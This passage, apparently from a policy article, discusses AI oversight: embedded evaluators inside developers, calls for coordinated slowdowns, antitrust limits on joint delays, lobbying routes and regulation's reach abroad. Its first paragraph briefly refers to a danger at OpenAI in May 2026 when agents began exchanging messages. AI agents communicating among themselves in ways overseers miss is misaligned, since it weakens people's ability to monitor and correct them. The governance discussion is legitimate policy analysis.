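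Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, could help with this. They can talk to testers and see raw results, while a yearly auditor mostly sees what the company has recorded. An evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have recognised the danger when agents began exchanging messages. But evaluators need the company's permission to be there, so they may hesitate to criticise it. Managers can also ignore evaluators who can't warn a regulator or the public. In September, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to admitting embedded evaluators and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

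### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which accompanied Anthropic's commitment, also called for developers to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but slowing down alone is much more expensive because its customers may leave. If all its rivals slow down too, those customers have no better product to switch to.

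For the same reason, a joint delay can look like cartel behaviour. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with less choice, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Ball warns that developers could face antitrust trouble even for sharing safety information, and suggests that they share it through a government body or a private regulator.

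Congress could exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, or give a regulator the power to order a slowdown. Developers can safely lobby together for either change, because US courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Strine wants to limit companies' political influence, but using that influence may be developers' safest legal route to a joint slowdown.

Such a law would still have limited reach abroad. Strine thinks nobody can stop AI from accelerating, and in 2025 Ball saw no path to a global regulator. Rules about sales have more effect abroad than rules about training, because a foreign developer has to follow European rules for any model it offers to European customers. European officials would find it much harder to inspect a model that the developer trains and uses only in its own country.
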